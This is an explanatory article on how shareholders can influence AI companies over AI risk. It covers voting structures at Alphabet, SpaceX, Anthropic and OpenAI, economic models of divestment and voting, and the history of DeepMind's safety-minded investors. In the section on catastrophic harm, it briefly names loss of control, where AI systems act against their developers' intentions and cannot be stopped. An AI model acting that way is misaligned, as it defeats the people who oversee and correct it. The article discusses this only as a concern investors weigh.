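# Shareholder engagement and investor activism on AI risk

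## What can the part-owner of an AI company make it do?

Shareholder engagement on AI risk is the effort by people who own part of an AI company to change how it handles the dangers of its technology. They talk to its managers, vote at its annual meeting, put requests to a vote of their fellow shareholders, sit on its board and occasionally sue it. Investors have long used the same methods over tobacco, apartheid-era South Africa and climate change. The companies that matter most on AI are Alphabet, which owns Google and the laboratory Google DeepMind; Microsoft, Meta and Amazon; OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company. SpaceX had recently merged with Musk's AI company xAI when it filed to sell shares, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026).

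Until 2026 the public could buy shares only in Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. SpaceX then raised $75 billion in a public offering in June, and Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, valuing the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). OpenAI is still private, and its listing has slipped to 2027, according to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026). A saver with a brokerage account can therefore own part of six of these seven companies, though this does not necessarily give them much say in how the companies are run.

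A part-owner can directly make an AI company do very little. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and under Delaware law the shareholders choose the board of directors, which runs the business. Holding shares, even a majority of them, doesn't give anyone the power to order the company to delay a model or pay for a safety test. A majority owner who wants those things has to install directors who also want them, and other shareholders have to rely on persuasion.

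### Rights in a listed company

Alphabet's annual meeting of June 2026 is a fair example of what shareholders get to decide. The ballot had fourteen items, and the first was the election of ten directors. Every director stands for election each year, and shareholders may remove a director with or without cause, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). But a nominee who fails to win a majority only has to offer to resign, and a committee of the board then considers the offer, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis of the company's filings.

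Some shareholder votes do bind management. Stock exchange rules required Alphabet to get its shareholders' consent before adding 200 million shares to its employee stock plan. Mergers and changes to a company's charter need a shareholder vote too. In all these cases, though, the board writes the proposal and shareholders can only approve or reject it. Bylaws are the main exception, since shareholders can usually amend them on their own initiative, but the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 2008 that a bylaw may not commit directors to actions their duties would forbid.

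Other votes are advisory. Alphabet's shareholders vote every three years on top executives' pay, but the board can leave the pay unchanged whatever the result. The last ten items in June were shareholder proposals, which are requests that a shareholder puts to a vote of all the others. In the United States these proposals are usually not binding, so a board can lose the vote and still decline to act. Alphabet's board opposed all ten, and none passed.

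Shareholders have two further rights that do not depend on the annual meeting. They can ask to inspect certain records, such as board minutes, if they have a proper purpose, and they can sue, for instance on the company's behalf against directors who neglected their duties. OpenAI and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Ordinarily, only shareholders can sue to enforce that balance.

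Shareholders have no right to private meetings with a company. Alphabet says it talks with shareholders throughout the year and passes their views to the board, but it chooses whom to meet and what to do afterwards. Large institutions put a good deal of effort into such meetings as part of what they call stewardship, which means using an owner's rights on behalf of the people whose money they manage. A company has more reason to listen to a shareholder who could vote out a director, but at most of the leading AI companies the shareholders in these meetings can't do that.

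### Shares with more votes than others

Alphabet's insiders can defeat any shareholder proposal because the company has a dual-class share structure, in which some shares carry more votes than others. Alphabet actually has three classes. Class A shares have one vote each. Class B shares, which insiders hold and which do not trade, have ten. Class C shares have none, though they make up 45% of all shares. Class B makes up 6.9% of the shares but carries 58.9% of the votes, so if every Class A holder supported a proposal and Class B holders opposed it, it would get about 41% and fail.

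One of the ten proposals in June asked Alphabet to move to one vote per share, and it received 31.1% of the vote. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that support was 95.9% among independent shareholders, meaning those other than founders and other insiders. The estimate assumes that every Class B share voted, and voted with the board. Outsiders cannot check this because Alphabet does not publish results by class. If holders of a twentieth of the Class B votes had not voted, the independent figure would fall to about 87%, which is still a large majority, but the proposal would have failed either way. The same method puts independent support for John Hennessy, who chairs the board, at 54%, compared with an official 85%.

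The founder's position is even stronger at SpaceX. Axios reported that Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the offering. SpaceX told buyers in its *S-1/A*, an amended prospectus, that Musk's Class B shares would elect a majority of the board, and that he would also decide the remaining seats for as long as he held most of the combined vote. Only Class B holders can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director. Pension funds complained in a letter, quoted by Fortune (2026), that removing Musk against his wishes was impossible "as a mathematical matter".

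Anthropic reached a similar result in a more unusual way. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus of 26 October, states that the co-founders jointly own a company that holds a single share of Class F stock, which has no claim on profits but carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally. A separate trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors. Public buyers of Class A shares split the remaining 49.9% of the general vote, however many shares the company issues. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the company's warning that these buyers "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". However, if most of the seven co-founders cannot agree, the Class F share follows the split among Class A votes, and the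 public in effect decides. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three co-founders for 90 days.

Arrangements like these used to be unusual. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Big investors object because they think people who put up most of the money should have a matching say, but they still buy the shares. Companies answer that founders need room to plan. Ritter's numbers partly support the companies, since technology firms that listed with dual-class shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed slightly. I would not rely heavily on that comparison, because founders of the most promising companies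 are also best placed to insist on keeping control.

A founder with a guaranteed majority of the votes can ignore shareholders who ask for more caution about AI risk, and also those who would punish caution for costing revenue. Which of these matters more depends on the founder, and on whether outside shareholders would vote for safety if their votes counted.

### Rights in a private company

Before a company lists, an investor has whatever rights it can bargain for. The strongest is usually a seat on the board. A director votes on the company's largest decisions, including who runs it, but owes a duty to the company and not to the investor who appointed them. A board observer may attend meetings and see the papers but cannot vote. Information rights entitle an investor to regular accounts and budgets. Veto rights let an investor block decisions listed in the contract, typically the sale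 of the company or the issue of shares that would rank ahead of the investor's own. Some investors accept shares with no vote, as Amazon and Google have at Anthropic. An investor's contractual rights often lapse when the company lists.

Money does not reliably buy these rights. Microsoft held roughly 27% of OpenAI when the company reorganised in October 2025, slightly more than the 26% held by the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls it. Yet the Foundation appoints every director, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. The Delaware Attorney General (2025) made this sole power of appointment a condition of allowing the reorganisation, and the California Attorney General (2025) secured the same commitment for as long as the Foundation keeps its Class N stock. The Foundation's safety committee can also halt the release of a model. That power is the closest thing to a safety veto at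 any of these companies, and no investor obtained it by buying shares.

OpenAI's other shareholders do have one power, which is to remove directors. This takes a two-thirds shareholder vote, and the other shareholders may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), written by critics of the reorganisation. The October 2025 stakes make this power very hard to use. If each share has one vote and the threshold counts all shares, everyone apart from the Foundation has 74% of the votes. Holders of nine-tenths of those votes would have to agree, which would be impossible without Microsoft. If they succeeded, the Foundation would choose the replacement.

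### Who holds the votes

| Company | Who controls the vote | What is left for other shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Co-founders Larry Page (27.4%) and Sergey Brin (25.3%), as of April 2026 | A minority; BlackRock, the largest disclosed outside holder, has 2.5% |
| Meta | Founder Mark Zuckerberg, through shares with ten votes each | A minority |
| Microsoft | No controlling holder; one vote per share | The deciding vote, if large institutions agree |
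| Amazon | No controlling holder; one vote per share, with founder Jeff Bezos well short of a majority | The deciding vote, if large institutions agree |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints all directors | Removal of some directors by a two-thirds vote |
| Anthropic | A trust elects most directors; the co-founders' Class F share has 50.1% of the general vote | 49.9% of the general vote; none for Class N holders such as Amazon and Google |
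| SpaceX (owner of xAI) | Elon Musk, with 85.1% before the June 2026 listing | A minority |

Microsoft and Amazon are therefore the only companies on the list where outside shareholders could win a contested vote by agreeing among themselves. Microsoft also owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon owns part of Anthropic, but neither stake lets its owner choose the directors. At the other five companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, a campaign can succeed only by persuading the people who hold control, or by making refusal embarrassing or expensive for them.

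### What investors mean by "AI risk"

Investors use "AI risk" to mean several different worries, and a vote on one is poor evidence of opinion on another. Misinformation is the worry that AI systems will produce or spread falsehoods. Vancity Investment Management asked for a report on it at Alphabet's 2026 meeting. Privacy covers what companies do with the data they collect and train on. Zevin Asset Management (2026) urged Alphabet's shareholders to support a report on gaps in how the company oversees customer and user data in Google Services and Google Cloud, and the National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, asked about the data used to train AI. Labour concerns are about job losses and the treatment of workers whom employers monitor or manage with AI. The military and surveillance worry is about the sale of AI and computing services to armed forces, police and governments.

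Catastrophic harm is different in scale. It includes an AI system helping somebody to make a weapon capable of mass casualties, and loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions and people cannot stop them. Anthropic itself warned prospective shareholders of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Lichtenberg noted. Yet none of the ten proposals at Alphabet in 2026 had this as its declared subject. The closest came from SHARE, a Canadian group acting for the pension plan of the United Church of Canada, which asked the company to write oversight of AI into the charter of its audit committee. A committee with that job might look into loss of control, or might spend its time on privacy fines. (Investors also raise the water and electricity that data centres consume, which is a cost of building AI more than a danger from what it does.)

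After a privacy scandal, a company pays fines and loses customers, so even a shareholder who cares only about returns has a reason to want to prevent one. But most of the damage from an AI catastrophe would fall on people who own no shares in the company, and the risk may not affect next year's earnings. An investor who wants protection against a catastrophe therefore has to ask the company to weigh harm to outsiders, or persuade other shareholders that their own wider interests are at stake.

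### Influence and hedging

Some people who worry about AI own shares in AI companies as a hedge, not to change the companies. If AI advances quickly, the shares should rise, giving their owners more money when they most need it to fund safety work or replace a lost salary. Alphabet's Class C shares, which carry no votes, serve this purpose as well as any. But an investor who wants influence needs votes, access to the company or a board seat, and has to ask whether the money would do more good elsewhere.

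## When does buying shares for influence make sense?

Buying a large stake in an AI company to make it more careful is usually a poor use of money, but buying a few thousand dollars' worth can be worthwhile, because a larger holding gives no greater right to file a shareholder proposal. Pension funds and other institutions that already own shares face an easier choice, since they only need to decide how to use their votes. Most of this reasoning comes from economists who were thinking about polluting factories, and some of it doesn't apply well to AI.

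### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways people can respond when they are unhappy with an organisation. They can leave, which he called exit, or complain to those in charge, which he called voice. A shareholder exits by selling or refusing to buy, and uses voice by voting, filing proposals and talking to management. An investor can combine the two, for instance by threatening to sell unless something changes. According to *Effective Voice* (2020), Hirschman held that people who believe they have a real say are less likely to leave.

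Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) argue in *Exit versus Voice* that selling shares usually achieves less than keeping them and using the influence they give, even though selling looks like the stronger protest. In their model, each firm can be dirty or clean. A dirty firm does harm worth *h* to the world and can avoid it by spending *d*, so society is better off with a clean firm whenever *h* is greater than *d*. Some investors are slightly altruistic. When they make decisions, they count a dollar gained or lost by other people as λ dollars of their own, where λ is between 0 and 1.

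Now suppose the shareholders hold a binding vote on whether the firm should clean up. Each votes as if the result depended on that one vote, since a vote matters in no other case. A shareholder who owns a fraction *s* of the firm bears *s* × *d* of the cost. Everybody else gains *h*, less the rest of the cost. The shareholder therefore votes for the clean technology if

λ × [*h* − (1 − *s*) × *d*] > *s* × *d*

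A sole owner (*s* = 1) cleans up only if λ × *h* is greater than *d*, so a mildly altruistic owner will often refuse. But an investor who owns a tiny share of very many firms has an *s* close to zero and almost no personal loss. The condition then becomes *h* > *d* for any λ above zero, which is the test a benevolent planner would use. A majority of diversified, very slightly altruistic shareholders will therefore vote for the better outcome, and the selfish minority must pay its share of the cost.

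Broccardo and colleagues illustrate this with the chemical company DuPont, which in 1984 could have spent $19 million to incinerate a toxic substance but instead released it into the Ohio River, causing about $350 million in damage. The Bronfman family owned roughly a fifth of DuPont, so incineration would have cost the family $3.8 million. The family would therefore have preferred to pollute unless it valued other people's dollars at more than about one cent each. Incineration would have cost someone with a diversified portfolio of $500,000 only 19 cents. The calculation is hypothetical, and there is no evidence that the family took part in the decision.

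Divestment has to work through the share price. If enough investors sell, the price falls, and managers who care about it may clean up to win the sellers back. But investors who don't mind the harm then buy the cheaper shares. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales wrote in an earlier summary, *Exit vs. Voice* (2020), that if 10% of investors sell, fewer than 10% of firms become clean. Sellers also give up a profitable investment, so each has a reason to leave the sacrifice to others. Unless the most altruistic investors are willing to pay most of the clean-up bill themselves, nobody in the model sells and no firm changes.

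Exit does attract more attention than a shareholder vote. Newspapers report a vote twice at most, but an exit campaign makes news each time a famous institution joins it, and Broccardo and colleagues concede that this may change people's minds in ways their model leaves out. The firms in their model are also not raising money when investors divest, and exit can matter more when a company is. A fund that sells Alphabet shares passes them to another investor, whereas a fund that declines to join a private company's funding round withholds cash from the company. Even then, the refusal has little effect if other investors are eager to step in, as they were when Anthropic listed.

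### When a founder holds the votes

The result about voting generously assumes that shareholder votes bind the company, that everybody knows the size of the harm, and that diversified investors who care at least a little about other people hold most of the votes. The last assumption fails when a founder holds most of the votes, even if most of the investors fit that description. Broccardo and colleagues cite Mark Zuckerberg's voting majority at Facebook, now Meta, as a case where engagement cannot work. One possible explanation for such majorities from their model is that founders who expect later shareholders to choose the clean technology at the expense of profit have a reason to write a dual-class structure into the company's charter at the start.

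Suppose that delaying a model would cost Alphabet's shareholders $100 billion and spare the rest of the world $500 billion in expected harm. An investor who owns a hundred-millionth of the company would lose $1,000, and would vote for the delay if they cared even slightly about others. The Class B holders, who own 6.9% of the company, would lose $6.9 billion. By the formula above, they would vote for the delay only if they valued a dollar for someone else at least as much as 1.7 cents for themselves.

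A founder may well meet that standard. But the outcome now depends on the conscience and beliefs of one or two people. A founder who puts the expected harm at $50 billion would refuse the delay however altruistic he was, and no majority of outside shareholders could overrule him. Such disagreements are more likely over AI than over DuPont's chemical, because researchers could estimate the costs at DuPont from court documents, while nobody can look up the probability that people will lose control of an AI system.

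Saint-Jean (2025) classified American mutual funds by their holdings and votes, then tested how well exit and voice worked on real companies. Voice generally worked, particularly when directors were up for re-election. Exit worked mainly at firms where the chief executive's wealth was tied to the share price. The founders of Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX need not fear an election, but much of their wealth is in the shares, so a falling price might trouble them more than a lost vote. But investors with ethical objections would first have to lower the share price of a company worth trillions of dollars.

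### The universal owner

A universal owner is an investor so diversified that when one company harms the economy, the investor's other holdings lose value. Such an investor has a financial reason to want a polluter to stop, because the pollution harms other companies in the portfolio. Campaigners have taken up the idea. The Shareholder Commons, a non-profit, counted 64 companies facing proposals of this type at their 2024 meetings, according to Sustainable Investor's *Systemic Risk on the Ballot*. SHARE's *Investor Briefing on Responsible AI* (2026) also separates risks to a single company from risks that run across sectors.

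The argument works well for some AI harms. A model might add $50 billion to its developer's value but have a 1% chance of enabling a cyberattack that takes $10 trillion off the rest of the stock market. An investor who owns shares only in the developer would want it released. For investors who own a slice of every company, the expected loss of $100 billion outweighs the $50 billion gain, so they should want it held back. They should also dislike races between developers. If Alphabet cuts short its testing to take customers from Microsoft, a fund that owns both companies gains little and still bears the added risk.

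The argument weakens when faster AI deployment raises the value of the whole portfolio, and AI now makes up a good part of any diversified portfolio. The ten largest American companies account for about a quarter of a standard index of global shares, according to Cambridge Associates' *Has Artificial Intelligence Made Market Concentration Less Risky?* (2026). Many of the recent winners among chipmakers, utilities and industrial firms depend on the same AI spending. If fast deployment would raise the value of everything an investor owns by 10%, an investor who cared only about average returns would accept up to a 9% chance of losing the entire portfolio. Most people are more cautious than that with their savings, but an owner with purely financial goals could still rationally vote for a risk that would appal the public.

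An investor also cannot lose more than the value of its portfolio. If an AI catastrophe killed millions of people, a universal owner calculating its losses would count their deaths only as a fall in share prices. Broccardo and colleagues set the universal owner argument aside because they wanted to account for harm to people who are not investors. The argument therefore gives a self-interested fund good reason to worry about a market crash, but much less reason to value human survival as highly as most people do.

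### Votes without exposure, exposure without votes

A share normally combines a vote with a financial stake, but investors can buy the two separately. A call option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price before a set date. Its value rises with the share price, but it carries no vote until the holder uses it to buy the share. People who save through an index fund also have a financial stake without a direct vote, because the fund's manager usually votes the fund's shares.

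An investor can also do the reverse by buying shares and then hedging them, for example with a contract that pays out when the price falls. The investor keeps the votes but has little financial stake in the company's success. The law professors Henry Hu and Bernard Black named this "empty voting" in 2006. In a well-known case from 2004, the hedge fund Perry Capital bought almost 10% of the drug company Mylan and hedged the position. Perry also owned shares in King Pharmaceuticals, which Mylan was planning to buy at a generous price, so Perry stood to gain if Mylan's shareholders approved the deal, even if it was bad for Mylan.

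An AI safety group could use the same technique to vote for a costly precaution without losing money when the share price fell. In the formula, hedging brings *s* close to zero even for a large shareholder. But someone who wanted the company to be reckless could use it just as easily, and other shareholders have good reason to distrust a voter who does not share their losses. Hedging also costs money and provides no extra votes.

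For some charities the financial exposure is what makes the shares worth buying. Roth Tran (2017), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, considers a foundation that exists to reduce some harmful activity. The foundation invests its endowment, then events determine both how much harm there is and what the investments are worth, and then it spends the money fighting the harm. Moving a dollar from an ordinary asset into the objectionable company changes the foundation's expected utility by

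Cov(usefulness of a dollar, extra return) + average usefulness of a dollar × average extra return

The first term is a covariance, which is positive if the company does unusually well when the foundation most needs money. A charity that fights lung cancer may therefore want more tobacco stock than an ordinary investor would hold, even if tobacco's average return is no better. Roth Tran calls this "mission hedging".

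For AI, it is debatable whether that covariance is positive or negative. Suppose a foundation has $100 million, and AI is equally likely to advance fast or slowly. An index fund would leave the foundation with $100 million either way, while AI shares would leave it with $150 million if progress is fast and $50 million if it is slow. If a dollar of safety spending does three times as much good under fast progress as under slow, AI shares do 25% more good than the index fund. If a dollar does only half as much good under fast progress, because the money arrives too late to change much, AI shares do about 17% less. If the shares are in a private company, the foundation may also be unable to sell them in time.

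Roth Tran told the American Economic Association (2019) that mission hedging was "a specific strategy for specific foundations" and not an argument against divestment in general. Donors to AI safety disagree about whether mission hedging suits them. Those who own AI shares argue that prominent founders can raise money without their help. Critics reply that investing signals approval, and that people who profit when an AI company does well may hesitate to criticise it or to fund anything that would hurt it.

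Roth Tran mentions shareholder activism only in a footnote, as a side benefit that could not justify a large holding, because an investor needed just $2,000 of stock to file a proposal under the 1998 US rule.

### What a large stake buys

The expected benefit of a campaign is the chance that it causes a change, multiplied by the value of that change, less the campaign's costs. One per cent of a $3 trillion company costs $30 billion. Because the buyer can resell the shares, the campaign's costs are the added risk of holding $30 billion in one company instead of a diversified portfolio, and the expense of buying and selling on that scale. The table assumes costs of half a per cent of the stake a year, or $150 million. It compares the stake with a $5,000 holding and a proposal that takes $100,000 of staff and legal time. The chances of success are guesses, and the safety change is assumed to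 be worth $1 billion to the world.

| | 1% stake | Small holding and a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Money tied up | $30 billion | $5,000 |
| Cost for one year | $150 million | $100,000 |
| Chance of causing the change | 2% | 0.1% |
| Expected benefit before costs | $20 million | $1 million |
| Expected benefit after costs | −$130 million | $900,000 |
| Chance needed to break even | 15% | 0.01% |

The stake is twenty times as likely to work as the proposal but still loses money. If the change were worth $100 billion, which is possible for a measure that prevents a catastrophe, the stake would come out $1.85 billion ahead, far better than the proposal. A campaigner who believes the change is worth that much should then ask what else $150 million a year could do, since it would pay for a great deal of safety research or lobbying.

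The 2% figure is also questionable. If the $3 trillion company had Alphabet's share structure and all its shares had the same price, $30 billion of Class A stock would carry about 0.85% of the votes. A holder that large would get meetings with senior managers but could not outvote the founders. A large purchase makes more sense at Microsoft or Amazon, where a close vote could remove a director, or in a young private company that needs money badly enough to offer a board seat in return.

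For institutions that already own the shares, seeking influence mostly takes the time of a few employees. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026) drew on 60 interviews and on roundtables with 62 institutional investors from 12 countries, most of them represented by their stewardship teams. Its starting point is that people who work on AI governance have paid little attention to what investors could do.

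### Free-riding, trustees and growth

A shareholder who pays for a campaign bears the whole cost, but everybody shares the benefit. Broccardo and colleagues suggest that a fund could solve this by charging its investors a fee and spending it on proposals, but the fund would attract only fairly altruistic people. If a campaign at DuPont had cost $1 million, an investor would have needed a λ of about 0.003 to contribute, which is millions of times higher than the λ needed to vote the right way. For AI, philanthropists can fund the campaigns, since they already pay for things that mostly benefit other people.

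Small investors may also not bother to vote. Some asset managers have begun to let the people whose money they manage choose how their shares are voted, but few of those people take part, according to *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (2025). The paper proposes training AI systems on each shareholder's preferences and letting them vote on the shareholder's behalf.

Fiduciary duty is a harder obstacle. Trustees must use other people's money for those people's benefit, and if the law counts only financial benefit, a pension fund cannot buy shares to campaign for the public good. Broccardo and colleagues regard this narrow reading as an important limit on their result. There is still dispute about how narrow the law is. When student protesters demanded that universities divest from Israel, most university leaders refused, citing fiduciary duty, institutional neutrality or both.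 In *Divesting University Endowments*, Schanzenbach and Sitkoff (2026) found widespread confusion about the principles that apply.

Trustees who already own AI shares have more freedom, because they can vote for precautions on the ground that an accident would hurt the portfolio. European and British funds go further than American ones, according to Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026). The pension funds of San Francisco's city employees and of Vermont treat AI as a risk to individual companies, whereas Railpen, which manages British railway workers' pensions, also considers harm to society. A foundation set up to reduce AI risk has even more freedom, because the campaign directly serves its purpose.

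Finally, owners may want growth. Majority Action cites a survey of 800 institutions, with more than $17 trillion between them, in which 96% were investing in AI-related opportunities and 75% expected a "profound increase in economic productivity" within ten years. *Technology governance shareholder activism* offers a more hopeful theory, in which shareholders of technology firms should prefer products that do less damage to society than executives would choose. It found that proposals to steer technology towards less risk had grown to a fifth of all shareholder initiatives at the fifty largest technology firms by 2024. But anyone with a small holding can file a proposal, so the number filed is weak evidence of what most shareholders want.

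The same doubt applies to a more ambitious idea in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, which proposes open share ownership as a way to govern AI that matches human abilities in every area. One reader replied that this could work only if regulators made the company put most of the investment into safety research and existing shareholders gave up much of their voting power. A government strong enough to impose those conditions could also regulate the company directly.

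## What did safety-minded investors gain at DeepMind?

Investors who worried about AI gained a seat on DeepMind's board and easy access to its founders, but they lost the seat when Google bought the company in January 2014. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman had founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task at least as well as a person. Most investors wanted to hear about a product, which DeepMind didn't have. The few who took the goal seriously disagreed about whether to hope for AGI or fear it.

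### Who invested, and why

*DeepMind and Google*, Hodson's 2019 investigation for The Economist's magazine 1843, reports that Peter Thiel, a Silicon Valley billionaire, supplied £1.4 million of DeepMind's first £2 million in funding. In a 2009 talk, Thiel had said his biggest fear was that the Singularity, an expected burst of progress driven by self-improving machines, would take too long to arrive.

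Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who made a fortune from Skype, feared the technology itself. In 2009 he spent four hours in an airport restaurant with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who was known for arguing that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and came away persuaded, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023). Tallinn told Semafor that he invested in AI companies to "displace money that doesn't care". On the podcast *Pausing the AI Revolution*, Labenz says Tallinn also wanted a say in organisations that might take too much risk.

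Elon Musk invested about $8 million in DeepMind in 2013. He told CNBC the next year that he was not after a profit: "I like to just keep an eye on what's going on with artificial ..." (Shen, 2017). In a longer transcript, quoted in the LessWrong post *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*, he added that he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome".

Both men gave these explanations after selling their shares, and people tend to remember their own motives favorably. Tallinn's explanation is easier to believe because his concern predated his investment. According to *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat 2018*, by 2018 he had been giving money to groups working on threats to human survival for about ten years.

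### What rights they had

Luke Nosek of Founders Fund, Thiel's investment firm, joined DeepMind's board in February 2011 and Tallinn joined that December, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for DEEPMIND TECHNOLOGIES LIMITED (07386350)*. Tallinn's biography at the Future of Life Institute, a charity he co-founded, describes him as a "former investor director", the British term for a director appointed by an investor. Companies House, the official register of British companies, lists everyone who has sat on DeepMind's board, and Musk is not among them. He may have had a right to see the company's accounts and plans, but his contract is not public.

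Tallinn got a board seat although his fund owned only about 1% of DeepMind, which would not normally be enough for one. Founders Fund already had a seat without asking for any caution, so the founders were not making a special concession to safety. Legg and Suleyman joined the board on the same day as Tallinn, which gave the founders three of the five seats. A sixth director, the executive Bart Swanson, joined in June 2013. From then on, Tallinn could have tied a vote against the founders if both of the other non-founders had sided with him, but he could not have won one. There is no public account of him trying. The seat gave him a regular chance to raise his worries with the people running the company.

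Tallinn's other aim, to take the place of investors who cared less about safety, is harder to assess. If DeepMind could easily have raised the same sum elsewhere, he kept out such an investor, though another investor with a 1% stake would also have had little influence. If money was scarce, his investment helped to keep a company in business that was trying to build the technology he feared. There are signs that it was scarce. Thiel stopped investing by late 2012 because he thought DeepMind had become too expensive and too mainstream, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company.

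### The sale to Google

Google did not disclose what it paid for DeepMind. Press reports at the time put the price between $400 million and $500 million, according to *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), while later accounts say $600 million or $650 million. Hodson puts the early investors' return at 5,000%. At these prices, Tallinn's 1% would have been worth between $4 million and $6.5 million.

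Accounts also differ on whether DeepMind had to sell. Hodson reports that it had plenty of cash and a plan to pay for research by designing games. Mallaby says it was short of money and its chief executive was tired of asking for more. Facebook offered more than Google, but Hassabis turned it down because he thought Mark Zuckerberg didn't see that AI mattered more than virtual reality or 3D printing. Musk also tried to buy DeepMind, saying he wanted to safeguard it for humanity. The *Book review* judges that Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

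DeepMind's choice of buyer was probably its most important decision about who would control its technology, and the investors who cared about safety do not seem to have influenced it. One of them bid for the company and lost. Musk may even have helped start the bidding, since he had boasted to Google co-founder Larry Page about owning part of DeepMind.

### The conditions, and who could enforce them

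DeepMind's founders did get promises from Google. Hassabis spent much of 2013 negotiating, and the two companies signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, according to a person familiar with the deal who spoke to Hodson. The agreement gave a panel called the Ethics Board control of any AGI that DeepMind built, so that Google could not take the technology unilaterally. About a year after the sale, Hassabis said publicly that the terms also ruled out military and intelligence uses of DeepMind's work.

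According to Mallaby, Suleyman pressed hardest for the board. Tallinn was a director throughout the negotiations and may well have encouraged him, but neither Mallaby's book, as reviewed, nor Hodson's article credits an investor with the idea.

Enforcing the contract would have been difficult. On 24 January 2014 all six of DeepMind's directors resigned, including the three founders, and Google's appointees replaced them the same day. One appointee, an American attorney whose address was Google's headquarters in California, is still a director. According to Companies House, DeepMind's parent company, which is part of Alphabet, can appoint and remove DeepMind's directors. If Google had broken the agreement, DeepMind would have been the obvious party to bring a lawsuit, but Google had chosen the people who would make that decision. The founders could have sued if they had signed the contract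 personally, but its text is secret. Tallinn, Thiel and Musk no longer owned shares, so unless the contract named them, they had no more right to enforce it than a member of the public.

Google's need for the founders gave them better protection. Hodson found that many of DeepMind's researchers were more loyal to Hassabis than to Google and could have left for Facebook or Apple if he had gone. That gave him bargaining power, but only as long as the staff stayed loyal and Google could not manage without them.

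### What became of the promises

According to a 2014 magazine profile relayed by 9to5Google, Hassabis was setting up an ethics board inside Google to consider the possible downsides of advanced AI. Its membership has never been officially published, though a source told Hodson that all three founders sat on it. The board's best-known meeting was at SpaceX in 2015, and the guests included Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. No decision by the board has become public, and nobody has described a project that it stopped or changed. It may have had nothing to decide, since its main power applied to AGI, which DeepMind had not built.

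DeepMind set up other bodies that were easier for outsiders to observe. In 2017 it started a research unit on the social effects of AI (AFP, *Alphabet's DeepMind forms ethics unit for artificial intelligence*, 2017). Its health division, which handled hospital patients' records, had an outside review panel. One member, Mike Bracken, asked for the powers of a non-executive director, and Suleyman scoffed at the request, according to Hodson's sources. Bracken quit, thinking the panel was mostly for show. The panel's chairman, Julian Huppert, disagreed and argued that members had more freedom than directors because they could speak in public.

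In November 2018 Google absorbed DeepMind's health division, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that patient data would never be "linked or associated with Google accounts, products or services". DeepMind replied that no contract would move to Google without the hospital's consent and that the data would still not be used in Google's other products. Google may therefore have kept the promise as worded. But patients and hospitals had taken it to mean that DeepMind would operate separately from Google, which DeepMind's founders could not guarantee.

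The founders meanwhile wanted legal independence for the whole laboratory. When Google reorganised itself under Alphabet in 2015, Hassabis asked to make DeepMind a separate company, as Google's self-driving car unit later became. Alphabet's executives refused, saying that AI was too important to let go and that DeepMind had no customer except Google. In 2017 DeepMind's leaders told staff at a retreat in Scotland that they planned to break away anyway. They had little bargaining power, because DeepMind lost £282 million that year and the £54 million it billed for its services came from other Alphabet companies. In 2021 managers told staff that the talks had ended without an agreement. The founders had spent six years seeking independence, so they probably did not think the 2014 contract already protected them.

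After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and put Hassabis in charge of both. The merger gave him far more authority inside Google but also made him responsible for beating OpenAI to market, a situation he described to Mallaby the following spring as "wartime".

The limits on military work also weakened. Google had published AI principles in 2018, after its employees protested against a Pentagon contract, including a pledge not to build weapons or surveillance tools that broke international norms. In 2024, nearly 200 DeepMind employees signed a letter asking the company to drop its military contracts. Google deleted the pledge in February 2025. Hassabis and another executive signed the announcement, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together to support national security.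 The pledge was a Google-wide policy, separate from the terms of the sale, so deleting it did not necessarily break a contract. However, it is hard to see what remains of a bar on military use when Google owns DeepMind's models and sells them to governments.

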